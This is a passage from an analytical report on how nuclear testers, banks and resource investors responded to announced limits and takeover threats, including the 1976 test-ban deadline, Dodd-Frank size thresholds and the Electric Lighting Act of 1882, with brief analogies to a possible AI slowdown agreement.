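Government papers from the time support his account of the delay. *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger, 1974) set out Nixon's conditions in June, before the treaty was signed. The limit had to be at least 100 kilotons and could not start before January 1, 1976. Nixon also ordered a plan to complete "all essential testing" above 100 kilotons by that date, and asked for it by June 19.

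The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) called for the limit to start no earlier than July 1976, with no pause in testing before then. It also called for five tests a year above the limit for a limited period. Soviet negotiators proposed their own quota, but in his memorandum Kissinger told American officials to oppose it, and the final treaty had no quota. The treaty's starting date fell halfway between Nixon's minimum and the agencies' date.

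Graves said his side insisted on 18 months and won extra money for a faster program of large tests. The laboratories had trouble finishing in time, but Graves considered the program a success overall.

### The surge in Nevada

*United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) lists every known American test with an official or estimated yield, the energy an explosion releases. The table counts those above 150 kilotons. The ranges allow for two tests that were very close to the limit.

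| Year | January–June | July–December | Largest test above the limit (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1973 | 1 | 0 | 250 |
| 1974 | 0 | 2 | 200 |
| 1975 | 5–6 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 1976 | 8–9 | 0 | 900 |
| 1977 | 0 | 0 | None |

The United States conducted one large test in the 30 months before July 1974 and between 18 and 20 in the following 21 months. The testing agencies grouped tests by budget year, and most of the large ones belonged to the Bedrock and Anvil series. The largest, Kasseri, took place in October 1975. All the large tests of 1976 took place between January 3 and March 17. The laboratories conducted two on March 17, two weeks before the deadline.

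These counts depend on yield estimates, and for a few tests the estimate is only a broad range, such as 20 to 200 kilotons. Errors in the estimates could change one or two cells in the table but could not produce the pattern. The first test after the signing took place on July 10, 1974. The treaty probably had little to do with it, since a week is too short to prepare a test.

The evidence for a deliberate rush is stronger here than for logging, or for fishing, where El Niño was another possible explanation. In Nevada, there is a written order to finish the tests, a participant's account of carrying it out, and a cluster of tests just before the limit took effect.

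An earlier surge in American testing is harder to interpret. The United States carried out 98 tests in 1962 and 29 more by June 1963, compared with an average of 43 a year in the 1960s. Norris and Cochran attribute the surge to the coming ban on tests in the air, underwater and in space. But every American test after early November 1962 was underground, and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. Officials may have expected a wider ban. They were also responding to the Soviet Union, which had carried out no tests in 1959 or 1960 and then 59 in 1961, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

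### Tests moved forward and tests added

The total number of American tests, including joint tests with Britain, fell slightly during the rush, from 24 in 1973 to 23 in 1974, 22 in 1975 and 21 in 1976. The rush is not visible in these annual totals because the laboratories were replacing small tests with large ones. Many of the small tests could wait, since they would still be legal after March 1976.

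Without the limit, some of the large tests would still have happened, but later. Nixon's order covered "essential" tests, and Graves spoke of completing programs that already needed them. The fall to zero after March 1976 cannot show how many tests the laboratories moved forward, because the limit would have stopped large tests either way.

From 1969 to 1973 the United States set off about seven devices above 150 kilotons, or 1.4 a year. At that rate, 18 to 20 tests would have taken 13 or 14 years, until 1987 or 1988. Planners in 1974 probably had no firm need for tests so far ahead. Either new missile programs would have raised the pace even without a treaty, or the deadline led to some tests that would otherwise never have taken place.

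A designer who can test next year may wait to see whether the military still wants a warhead. When this year is the last chance, it makes sense to test a design that may later be cancelled. The laboratories also had a reason to describe doubtful tests as essential, since the extra money depended on it. Both explanations are plausible, and the surviving figures do not show how many tests each accounts for.

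The rush matched fewer years of earlier testing by energy released than by number of tests. Its large tests released about 8.4 megatons in total (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons), while a single test in Alaska in November 1971, Cannikin, released just under 5 megatons by Norris and Cochran's upper figure. The number of tests is probably the better measure for weapons development, since a designer can learn as much from a 500-kiloton explosion as from one ten times larger.

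### What Soviet testing shows

The Soviet Union had more large tests to give up under the limit than the United States did. Official Russian data list 18 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons from 1969 to 1973, more than twice the American number. But the evidence that the Soviet Union rushed to test before the limit took effect is much weaker than the evidence that the United States did.

Annual totals of Soviet tests show no surge. The Nuclear Weapon Archive counts 24 in 1972, 17 in 1973, 21 in 1974, 19 in 1975, 21 in 1976 and 24 in 1977, including explosions for civilian engineering. For Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, one of the two main Soviet sites, the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* gives 14, 9, 15, 12, 16 and 15 for the same years. But American totals did not rise either, so flat totals do not rule out a switch to larger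 tests.

Yields are more informative. Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* puts the combined yield at 6.7 megatons in 1966–70, 21.2 megatons in 1971–75 and 4.8 megatons in 1976–80. The number of tests rose from 104 to 131 between the last two periods, so the average yield fell from about 200 kilotons to under 40, as one would expect from the limit.

Part of the high total for 1971–75 came too early to be a rush to test before the limit. Most of the largest Soviet underground tests took place at Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. IRIS's *Borovoye Archive for Novaya Zemlya Underground Nuclear Tests, 1967–1990* (2001) identifies the explosion of September 12, 1973 as the highest-yield Soviet underground test. It took place almost ten months before the signing, and the two governments only agreed to pursue a partial limit in the spring of 1974.

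The Soviet and American records also differ in the first quarter of 1976, the last three months in which tests above 150 kilotons were allowed. The United States set off eight tests of 200 to 900 kilotons in that quarter. Atomic Archive gives 180 kilotons as the largest Soviet test of 1976–80. If that is right, the Soviet Union set off nothing larger in that quarter, and any Soviet rush to test before the limit must have ended in 1975.

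The Soviet Union had new warheads to test before the limit. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976* estimated the yields of 15 tests from seismic waves and found that six were near 500 kilotons. Several of these six seem to have tested warheads for major strategic systems that entered service in the late 1970s. Moscow could therefore deploy those warheads after March 1976 without testing them again at full yield. It is unknown whether the treaty caused Moscow to test them sooner.

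### Fourteen years without ratification

The treaty was not legally in force when March 31, 1976 arrived. It did not cover peaceful explosions, which the Soviet Union used for projects such as storage caverns and gas wells. These explosions involve essentially the same technology as weapon tests, so without a matching limit, either side could have continued testing large warheads by calling the tests peaceful. The White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976) explained that the administration would not send the treaty to the Senate until the two countries had agreed on rules for peaceful explosions. Scowcroft (1976), in *PNE Verification Panel Meeting, March 5, 1976*, had already told Kissinger that there was virtually no prospect of ratification by the deadline.

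President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed the second treaty in May 1976, and it set the same 150-kiloton limit for any single peaceful explosion. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, each government announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the limit while awaiting ratification. The Senate did not approve either treaty until September 1990, and both entered into force on December 11.

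The Americans appear to have kept their word from the start. The laboratories had struggled to finish their program, and no ratified treaty barred another large test in April. But Norris and Cochran list no test above 150 kilotons from then through the end of 1977, and for later tests they generally give a yield range that ends at 150.

Soviet compliance with the limit was disputed for years. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the Soviet Union of violating it. Between 1976 and early 1985, the United States sent Moscow 13 inquiries about explosions that might have exceeded 150 kilotons, and Moscow sent eight of its own.

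Much of the disagreement came from the way each side measured the other's tests. A seismograph records how much the ground shakes, and analysts convert that into a yield with a formula based on tests of known size. American analysts based their formula on tests in Nevada. An explosion of the same size at Semipalatinsk sent out a stronger signal, partly because the rock was harder, so the American formula made Soviet tests look too large. Once seismologists corrected for this, their estimates for the seven largest Soviet explosions were nearly identical, close to 150 kilotons.

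*Lg magnitudes and yield estimates for underground Novaya Zemlya nuclear explosions* (Nuttli, 1988) used a different kind of seismic wave and estimated the largest explosion there since April 1976 at 145 kilotons. That estimate assumes that one formula for this wave works on every continent. Atomic Archive lists the biggest Soviet test of 1981–85 at 880 kilotons, which is hard to reconcile with the seismic studies and is probably a mistake.

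The two governments had expected some small breaches because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. Kissinger's memorandum allowed up to two slight, unintended breaches a year. FAS reports that the Soviet Union raised the same idea in the spring of 1974 and that the two sides later reached an understanding on it. Allowing for such breaches, the evidence favors general compliance. A few Soviet tests may have somewhat exceeded the limit, but seismic estimates at the time were too imprecise to distinguish a 150-kiloton test from a 180-kiloton one.

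The cluster of Soviet yields near 150 kilotons is also an example of staying just under a limit. The Soviet Union stopped larger tests but kept testing close to the maximum allowed.

### What the delay cost

The official American summary predicted that the treaty would significantly reduce the explosive force of new warheads on both sides. The rush to test before the limit weakened that effect for the weapons of the 1970s, because designers kept what they had learned from completed tests. Both countries already had large, tested warheads when the limit began.

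Later designs were different because no one could test them above 150 kilotons. But the treaty restricted only one part of weapons development, and its effect on what designers worked on is much clearer than any effect on their pace. American tests continued at about 20 a year through the 1970s and 1980s. Norris and Cochran's list for those years includes experiments with an X-ray laser and a probable test of a new warhead, the W79. Soviet testing became more frequent in the late 1970s.

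If the United States had otherwise kept testing at its 1969–73 pace, the treaty reduced the total number of tests only from about 1988, because of the American rush to test before the limit. If the new missiles would have required more large tests even without the treaty, it made up for the rush sooner. McDermott and colleagues estimated that the fishing ban took a year and a half to make up for the rush that preceded it.

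The treaty may not have been possible without a delay, and the same could be true of an international agreement to slow AI. Nixon made a delay a condition, and the agencies subject to the limit wanted a longer one. They would have opposed a treaty that took effect at once, and Nixon might have too. But Graves believed that Nixon, weakened by Watergate, was looking for dramatic agreements with Moscow, so Nixon might have accepted a shorter delay if the Soviet side had pressed for one.

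More large tests probably took place before the limit than was necessary. Nixon's condition was that the limit start no earlier than January 1, 1976, and eight or nine of the large tests came after that date. The laboratories could have moved some of them into 1975, but they were already having trouble keeping to the schedule. The treaty set a start date but did not cap the number of large tests before it. The quota that the agencies proposed would have allowed about nine tests in 21 months, half the number that took place, although it would also have permitted some large tests after March 1976.

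By March 1977 the American military was content with the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that the chiefs wanted the treaty ratified as soon as possible. They opposed a complete test ban, which President Jimmy Carter's administration was considering. If negotiations went ahead anyway, they wanted testing to continue during the talks and any ban to start late enough to finish the tests for key weapons. In May they sent the defense secretary a list of warhead programs to help decide which tests to keep if there was not time for all of them.

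## Banks near the size limits for nationalization and supervision

Banks in India and the United States have faced triggers based on size, whereas the fishing ban and the nuclear test limit took effect on set dates. India's government nationalized the country's larger private banks, measured by deposits, in 1969 and again in 1980. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 left banks in private hands but put those with more than $10 billion in assets under closer supervision, with stricter rules above $50 billion.

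### India's takeovers of 1969 and 1980

On July 19, 1969, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government nationalized 14 banks. It chose those with deposits of more than 500 million rupees (50 crore) and left out foreign banks, according to *50 Years of Bank Nationalization* (Singh, 2019). The 14 banks had 54 percent of the country's bank branches.

In April 1980, soon after returning to office, Gandhi nationalized the six private banks with deposits above 200 crore, or 2 billion rupees. That left about 10 percent of branches in private hands. The nationalized banks remained separate companies and kept most of their staff, but the central government replaced their directors with its own appointees.

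Cole (2008), in *Financial Development, Bank Ownership, and Growth. Or, Does Quantity Imply Quality?*, describes the 1980 bank nationalization as a surprise that gave banks no opportunity to get under the size limit. Cole also found no sign that the government had picked the limit to catch or spare particular banks.

Bankers had more reason to worry before the 1969 takeover, because the government was nationalizing other key industries in the same period. Cole quotes Prakash Tandon, a former chairman of Punjab National Bank, who recalled an "inexorable demand" for more control over banking after a long history of bank failures and complaints that credit went mainly to big industrial houses. But even a bank that feared nationalization would have needed to know the 50 crore figure in advance to hold below it, and there is no evidence that any bank did.

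### Growth between the two rounds

The larger private banks that escaped nationalization in 1969 knew the size limit, 50 crore (500 million) rupees in deposits, but did not stay below it. At the end of 1979, the 18 largest of those that would stay private the next year had average deposits of 732 million rupees, and the six that the government took over had more than 2 billion each. Inflation accounts for some of this growth, but a bank trying to stay below the limit would have had to restrain that growth too, because the limit was set in rupees.

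The size ranking of the private banks also changed little. Five of the six banks nationalized in 1980 had been among the six largest private banks in 1970. If the largest banks had slowed their growth to avoid notice, smaller rivals should have overtaken them, but only Punjab and Sindh Bank rose into the top six, from eleventh place. It displaced Bank of Rajasthan, which stayed private. Bank of Rajasthan's owners may have limited its growth out of caution, or it may simply have grown slowly.

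Cole compared the five smallest banks nationalized in 1980 with the 18 largest that were not. During the 1970s, the later nationalized banks grew 4 or 5 percentage points a year faster, but with so few banks, the difference could be due to chance. The difference shrank to 1 or 2 points when Cole allowed the effect of a bank's size on its growth to vary by decade.

This comparison would miss any caution that all the private banks shared, because if fear of another takeover had slowed them all equally, the two groups would still have grown at similar rates. But it does count against the idea that some banks were aiming for a safe size while others ignored the danger.

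After 1980, the remaining private banks had even more reason to expect another round of nationalization. Cole found that they grew at about the same rate as the newly nationalized banks through the 1980s. However, neither group had much control over its growth, because the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, set interest rates on both deposits and loans, and banks could open new branches mainly in rural places that had none.

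### What state ownership changed

Because the 1980 takeover was a surprise, Cole could measure its effect on lending. Cole looked at 1,513 towns and villages that each had a single, private bank branch just before the takeover. Some branches belonged to banks just large enough for the government to take, and others to banks that were too small. Cole compared places within the same district, adjusting for the size of the parent bank and for local deposits.

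Where the government took over the branch, total credit grew about 11 percentage points a year faster during the 1980s, but this faster growth did not continue in the 1990s. By 1992, agriculture's share of lending was 26 points higher. The share of farm credit more than six months overdue was 18 points higher. Villages with nationalized branches had no more irrigated land or wells than the others, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a modest gain.

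Private banks had the same lending targets and branch rules, so Cole attributes these differences to ownership. The estimates are based on only 23 banks, and the nationalized ones were on average five times as large as the others, a difference that statistical adjustments may not fully correct. Still, they suggest that the change of directors mattered. A bank that crossed the size limit lost control over all its lending, including the business it had built while small.

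Gandhi's government could surprise the banks because it nationalized them by decree. A bill in the U.S. Congress gives more warning, so the Dodd-Frank Act is a better guide to how companies respond to a known limit, although it threatened banks with stricter supervision rather than nationalization.

### Holding below $10 billion

An American bank with more than $10 billion in assets has an additional regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose manual for examiners is 924 pages long. The law also caps the fee the bank can charge merchants for a debit card purchase at 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, about half the earlier average. Under the original act, a bank that stayed above $10 billion for four quarters in a row also had to run annual stress tests, estimating its losses in a severe recession, and publish the results.

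*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, looked at banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets for about five years on each side of the law. It counted each bank once per quarter. The share of these observations below $10 billion rose from 48 percent before the law to 77 percent afterward. The post found no such shift among banks with $7 billion to $9 billion or $11 billion to $13 billion, which makes it unlikely that the slow recovery from the financial crisis caused the change.

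Banks just under the line also became less likely to cross it. Before the law, 15 percent of quarterly observations between $9 billion and $10 billion (25 of 167) were immediately followed by a full year above the line. After it, 7 percent were (16 of 217). If a bank's chance of crossing were the same each quarter, the average wait to cross would be about seven quarters before the law and fourteen after it, a delay of less than two years. The sample is smaller than it looks, because a bank that stayed at $9.8 billion for three years counts twelve times.

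Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, used an event study, which measures how share prices react to news. The reactions implied that investors expected the law to cost banks above the thresholds more than banks below them. Compared with other banks, those just below the thresholds increased their assets and total loans more slowly and charged higher interest on commercial loans.

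For the $10 billion line, *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) focuses on banks with $7 billion to $10 billion in assets. These banks expanded their lending more slowly than smaller banks but faster than larger ones, so the result depends on which group they are compared with. The smaller banks are probably the better comparison, since the law also affected the banks above the line.

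The two teams disagree about who bore the cost of slower growth. Ballew and colleagues found that banks near the line cut back on the securities they held as investments, but found no change in small-business lending or in the interest rates the team checked. Bouwman and colleagues had measured interest rates on syndicated loans, which several banks make together to a large borrower. Both findings could be right if banks raised prices for large companies but not for smaller customers. Either way, the banks bore some of the cost themselves, because Ballew and colleagues found that they earned a lower return on their assets while trying to stay below the line.

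### Jumping past the line

Ballew and colleagues counted 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion at some point before 2015. Only three of them were still under $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in deposits less quickly, and then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks.

Ballew and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as the fishing study did, with banks further from the size limit as the comparison group. The pattern fits the blog's finding that fewer banks were crossing the limit in any given quarter because they were waiting until they could cross in one large step. When the team compared each bank only with itself over time, the estimates were about as large but no longer distinguishable from chance, so the evidence for the pattern comes mostly from differences between banks of different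 sizes.

In an earlier policy brief (*Bright Lines*, 2018), the same researchers, Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, reported that banks approaching $10 billion were more likely to buy another bank than similar banks had been before the law. They also paid more and bought larger banks. Nicoletti told Knowledge at Wharton that they did this because much of the cost of complying is fixed, and a bank that suddenly becomes larger can spread it over more income-earning assets.

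For example, a hypothetical bank earns 1 percent a year on its assets, and crossing the $10 billion line costs it $10 million a year, whatever its size.

| Assets | Profit before compliance costs | Profit after compliance costs | Share of profit spent on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.9 billion | $99 million | $99 million | 0% |
| $10.1 billion | $101 million | $91 million | 9.9% |
| $10.9 billion | $109 million | $99 million | 9.2% |
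| $15 billion | $150 million | $140 million | 6.7% |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $190 million | 5.0% |

Between $10 billion and $10.9 billion, the bank earns less than it did at $9.9 billion. Growing at 5 percent a year, it would take about two years to get through that range. Merging with a bank half its size would take it past the range immediately. The merger makes sense only if the extra profit also covers the price of the other bank, but a buyer in this position can afford to pay a little more than others would. Labonte and Perkins (2021) call this an "in-for-a-penny-in-for-a-pound" strategy in *Over the Line*, a report for Congress.

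The real cost of compliance may be much lower than $10 million. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) infers the cost from how many banks stay just below each threshold, since more banks should do so when crossing is more expensive. By its estimate, the rules that begin at $10 billion in assets cost a bank just over $50 billion about $3 million a year, and the rules that begin at $50 billion cost it another $1 million. Banks' own estimates were considerably higher. At $3 million a year, the invented bank would recover its old profit at $10.2 billion in assets, and it would hardly need a merger to reach that size.

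So many of the mergers probably had other motives, with the size limit affecting their timing. Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, found that mergers were a major source of growth for midsized banks, adding 1.5 to 3 percentage points a year. Banks near a key Dodd-Frank threshold grew faster than others on average from 2010 to 2024, mostly by merging, while those that relied on their own business grew more slowly. But the study followed only banks that survived the whole period, which excludes any that stayed small until they were bought, so the results may exaggerate how often banks near the threshold became large.

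A bank's loss from the cap on debit card fees grows roughly in proportion to its card payments, unlike the cost of extra staff and stress tests. Federal Reserve economists estimate that banks above the threshold of $10 billion in assets lose a combined $10 billion or so a year. Merging does not dilute this loss, because if the acquired bank was also below the threshold, it loses its exemption from the cap too.

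Whether it is a problem for banks to stay below a size threshold depends on what lawmakers wanted. Liberty Street Economics points out that very large banks can endanger the whole financial system, so rules that discourage growth may be useful at higher thresholds. Mergers that take banks past a threshold are harder to defend on safety grounds. Ballew and colleagues found that banks moving quickly past the threshold bought larger and riskier banks than before, so a rule meant to make banking safer encouraged some of them to take on more risk immediately.

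### Raising the $50 billion line

Dodd-Frank set stricter capital and cash reserve requirements for banks with at least $50 billion in assets and required each to write a "living will" explaining how it could close down in an orderly way. A bank's business does not inherently change at that size. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) noted that the difference between each large bank and the next is small, which makes any single cutoff hard to justify.

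Fewer banks are near the $50 billion line, so there is less evidence. The New York Fed researchers could not establish whether banks were avoiding the line, while Alvero and colleagues found a cluster of banks below it. Ballew and colleagues counted only 25 acquisitions by banks around $50 billion, too few to show whether banks were jumping past it.

In May 2018, Congress passed a law easing these rules. Regulators then replaced the single threshold with smaller steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, which took effect in 2020. The $10 billion threshold stayed in place.

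The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found that the cluster below $50 billion shrank once the rule was gone, as expected if banks had been staying below that size because of the rule. Before the change, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. That share then fell, and the rate at which banks grew past $50 billion roughly doubled. A new cluster formed just below $100 billion, where several rules now began to apply, and a weaker one below $250 billion, where existing rules mostly became tighter.

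The doubling probably overstates the effect of the change. Government aid during the COVID-19 pandemic increased bank deposits, and inflation later raised the dollar value of banks' assets, so more banks would have passed $50 billion even without the change. The new cluster below $100 billion is better evidence, because the aid and inflation would have pushed banks past $100 billion too. The numbers are small, though. The Cleveland Fed counted four banks that grew past $100 billion before the change and five after it.

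Inflation also makes it hard to stay below a fixed dollar threshold for long. The Federal Reserve (2018) noted that such thresholds can bring more banks under stricter supervision over time unless banks curb their growth. American prices rose by about 40 percent from 2010 to 2024, according to Marsh and Jacobs. A bank with $7.2 billion in 2010 that grew only as fast as prices would have passed $10 billion by 2024. In June 2026, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that bank associations had asked the Federal Reserve to raise its thresholds and adjust them automatically.

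### When growth can outweigh the loss

Whether a company holds below a line or jumps past it depends on how much it can still grow and on whether the loss from crossing grows with it. Let V be the value of a bank just under the line, and suppose it could grow to k times that value. If crossing brings a fixed cost worth C, the bank gains by crossing when

(k − 1)V > C.

A large enough bank can always meet this condition. A bank stays below the size limit if it has poor prospects or nobody to buy, and crosses it if a merger is available. Most banks near $10 billion seem to have stayed below the limit until they found a suitable purchase, then crossed it.

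If the government instead takes a share s of the whole company, the owners keep k(1 − s)V. They gain by crossing only when

k > 1/(1 − s).

| Share of value the owners lose by crossing | How many times larger the company must become |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 100% | No size is enough |

The 50 percent row corresponds to the Sanders share tax, and the 60 percent row to the loss that the invented AI company faced earlier. Both rows leave out the cost of growing, which makes crossing the line even harder to justify. A merger can spread the cost of a compliance department over more assets, but it cannot reduce the share lost in a full takeover, because the government takes the added assets too. If crossing the line means a full takeover without payment, the owners do best to stay below it, however good the company's prospects.

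Compensation would reduce s, as would any doubt about whether the government will act. In India, size was what exposed a bank to takeover, though an owner might hope that a larger company would be harder to take over. Owners who expect to exceed the size limit anyway have little reason to leave profits in the business, because they can pay themselves dividends now, while reinvested profits may end up with the state.

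## Oil and electricity investment under threat of state takeover

The threat of a state takeover gives the owners of an oil field a reason to pump known oil faster and to drill fewer new wells.

### Pumping faster and drilling less

In 1975 the economist Ngo Van Long worked out how an owner should pump a known stock of oil if a government might nationalize it at some unknown time. The owner should pump faster at first than under secure ownership, because the threat lowers the expected return on oil left in the ground. The oil will then run out sooner, unless the government takes the field before that happens.

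Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, applied the same idea to equipment. Let r be the interest rate and π the chance each year that the owner loses everything. A dollar of profit due next year is then worth, in today's dollars,

(1 − π)/(1 + r).

With interest at 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of a takeover within the year, a dollar of oil profit due in a year is worth 86 cents to the owner today, compared with 95 cents if ownership is secure. The owner will leave a barrel in the ground for another year only if the profit on it is likely to rise by at least 16.7 percent.

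The lower value of future profit also makes new equipment less attractive. Suppose a well costs 100 to drill and then earns 30 a year for five years. The table uses these invented figures and 5 percent interest.

| Yearly chance of takeover | Rise in profit per barrel that justifies waiting a year | Value today of the new well's earnings | Worth drilling at a cost of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 130 | Yes |
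| 2% | 7.1% | 123 | Yes |
| 5% | 10.5% | 112 | Yes |
| 10% | 16.7% | 97 | No |

Drilling stops being worthwhile when the risk of takeover reaches about 9 percent a year. Above that, owners will pump existing wells harder but drill no new ones. Output may therefore rise at first, then fall as old wells run down and nobody replaces them.

Theory alone cannot show which effect is larger in the long run. Bohn and Deacon expected the answer to depend on how much equipment it takes to extract a resource. Clearing a forest takes little more than labor, so insecure ownership should mean fewer trees, but it could leave more oil in the ground because drilling takes much more equipment.

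### Forests and oil in insecure countries

Nobody records the chance that an owner will lose an asset, so Bohn and Deacon estimated it from each country's politics. They first compared total investment as a share of national output across 3,225 yearly observations from countries around the world. After adjusting for income, schooling, trade and a few other factors, they found that parliamentary democracies invested the most and monarchies the least, a difference of 8.5 percent of national output. The investment rate was 0.14 points lower for each additional percentage point in the yearly chance of a revolution.

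They combined these and other political features, such as assassinations and constitutional changes, into an index of ownership security, then tested whether it predicted how countries used their forests and oil. The table compares countries one standard deviation apart on the index, a typical difference between countries.

| Resource | What Bohn and Deacon measured | Difference in the more secure country |
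|---|---|---|
| Forests | Change in forest area from 1980 to 1985, in 71 countries | 2.3 percentage points better, about half the average change |
| Oil exploration | Wells drilled per year | 46% more |
| Oil production | Output as a share of known reserves | 25% higher |

Where ownership was insecure, forests disappeared faster, as with the North Carolina pines, but oil drilling and pumping were slower. The journal version of the paper, Deacon and Bohn (2000), reached the same general conclusion that ownership risk slows the use of some resources.

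The oil estimates are large, but they come mostly from comparisons between countries. The index hardly changes within a country, and it lost its predictive power when Bohn and Deacon gave each country its own baseline. Secure countries may also differ from insecure ones in ways the study could not measure. The forest result was less robust, since a method that gives less weight to extreme cases halved the estimate and left it statistically insignificant.

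Geology is the most obvious problem, because companies drill where they expect to find oil. Cust and Harding (2020) addressed this by comparing exploration on either side of national borders, assuming that borders do not follow oil deposits. They estimated, using data from 88 countries between 1966 and 2010, that companies drilled more than twice as much on the side with better institutions. Good institutions include much besides protection from takeover, but this result makes it unlikely that geology explains the drilling gap.

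Some evidence also suggests that producers pump faster when the danger of takeover rises suddenly. Bohn and Deacon looked at 25 countries individually and found a clear link between ownership security and production in only seven. Less secure ownership went with slower production in four of them and faster production in the other three, Iran, Iraq and Oman, where ownership was unusually insecure and changeable.

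*Oil at risk* (Merrill and Orlando, 2020) examines state oil monopolies in the Middle East and North Africa from 1996 to 2014. The monopolies increased production after political violence, with the increase detectable 6 to 15 months later. Attacks on the police and the government had the strongest effect, as one would expect if the producers feared losing control of their oil to a new regime. These producers already had fields in operation and could not move them abroad. Their response is compatible with private companies drilling less, because those companies can look for oil in another country.

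### The Electric Lighting Act of 1882

Parliament wrote the threat of takeover into law for Britain's first electricity companies, so researchers don't have to infer the risk from the country's politics. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, a parliamentary committee advised in 1879 that any private monopoly on electric lighting should be short, and that the local authority should then have the right to buy the equipment "on easy terms". Members of Parliament felt that earlier laws had been too generous to gas and water companies.

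The Electric Lighting Act of August 1882 followed that advice and let a local authority buy out a private supplier after 21 years for only the second-hand value of its equipment. The authority would owe nothing for goodwill, the extra value of an established business with paying customers. Critics called this provision the "Old Iron Clause".

Ministers knew that a short term before takeover could deter investors. The House of Commons had first settled on 15 years. Hansard for August 14, 1882 records Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible for trade, explaining why he now accepted 21. He said some installations would probably cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and he doubted that companies would spend so much for 10 or 15 years of income.

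Even a takeover 21 years away removed much of a supplier's value. At 5 percent interest, a steady income that would otherwise last forever loses 36 percent of its present value if it stops after 21 years, and 13 percent if it stops after 42. If the income grows by 3 percent a year, the losses are 67 and 45 percent, so a new industry that expected to grow had the most to lose from the clause. The second-hand price paid for the equipment would make up for some of the loss.

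### Investment before and after the 1888 amendment

Electrical companies raised money easily in early 1882. Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, counted £2.2 million in cash from public share and bond issues by 39 ventures that year. Thomas Edison had raised only about £370,000 before 1886. The boom was probably not a rush to beat the government's bill, which was before Parliament from April, because raising money early did not exempt a company from the bill's purchase clause.

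After 1882, investment in public electricity supply almost stopped. By early 1888 the government had granted companies 59 provisional orders and 5 licenses to supply electricity, but the responsible minister knew of no company that had used them, according to a speech in Hansard for March 5, 1888. A few companies, including one in Liverpool, did supply the public in these years, but most of the permits resulted in no supply.

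Lord Thurlow, who had business interests in electric lighting, led the campaign in the House of Lords to change the Act. According to Hansard, he said in March 1887 that companies could not raise capital for central power stations under it. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, agreed that the Act had "absolutely stifled" those who wanted to bring electric light to Britain.

The 1888 amendment extended the term to 42 years but still excluded goodwill. Thurlow had consulted most of the electric lighting companies and said they were satisfied that the longer term would bring in capital, according to Hansard for April 23, 1888. Other lords worried that companies would cut back as the purchase date approached, which a longer term could only postpone. The Earl of Crawford warned that a company would then have to "starve the business" to protect itself.

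Kennedy and Delargy found that a wave of new supply companies began selling shares in 1887, before the amendment passed but when people expected it to loosen the takeover rule, and that many of these companies had been waiting for the change. Large-scale electricity supply followed from 1888. Expecting a looser rule therefore led investors to act sooner, and the original rule had probably held investment back.

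### Rival explanations for the slow start

The 1888 amendment lengthened the term by 21 years and also reduced local authorities' power to obstruct private suppliers. The original Act had made that power wide, and some authorities in London demanded large deposits before work could begin. Because the two changes came together, the increase in investment doesn't show how much the longer term mattered on its own.

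A stock market crash was at least as important as the Act in the first few years. The largest electrical company, Anglo-American Brush, had sold other firms the right to use its lighting system. In August 1882, the month the Act became law, it paid out all the cash from these sales as a special dividend. The directors' bonuses depended on dividends, which is a simpler explanation for the payment than an attempt to get money out before a takeover. In December the company demanded more money from its shareholders to repay loans it had not disclosed, and its share price collapsed.

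Equipment makers then had great difficulty raising money, although the purchase clause applied only to electricity suppliers. When Anglo-American Brush offered 5,000 shares in May 1887, investors took 1,354. Kennedy and Delargy found that the little electrical investment made after the crash went more to supplying electricity than to making equipment, and that the investment in supply was more successful. If the takeover threat had been the main problem, supply should have done worse than equipment making.

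Kennedy and Delargy conclude that the Act inhibited investment, with important exceptions, but that the crash was the main reason Britain lagged behind other countries. Their earlier study, *Shorting the Future*, went further, arguing that the 1882 rules could not explain the industry's slow first decade. The later view better fits the wave of new companies in 1887.

Cheap gas and immature technology also discouraged investment. In the 1888 debate, the government's spokesman did not know whether the short term before takeover, the price of gas, or the technical difficulty of supplying electricity was to blame. One speaker said that an engineer who would have hesitated to supply a place a mile away in 1882 would now supply houses 30 miles away. Local authorities had obtained 15 provisional orders and 2 licenses and apparently had not used those either. They had no reason to fear a takeover,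 so something else was discouraging them, perhaps reluctance to risk local taxpayers' money on a new technology.

But electric light spread where the Act did not apply. A shipping line or hotel that generated its own electricity needed no permission and faced no compulsory purchase. By 1887 the big passenger lines and London hotels, theaters and clubs were installing electric light. These customers could afford a luxury, and their small systems did not need the meters and larger generators of a central station. These installations show that the lamps worked and that some people would pay for them, but not that a public supply could have competed with gas in ordinary homes.

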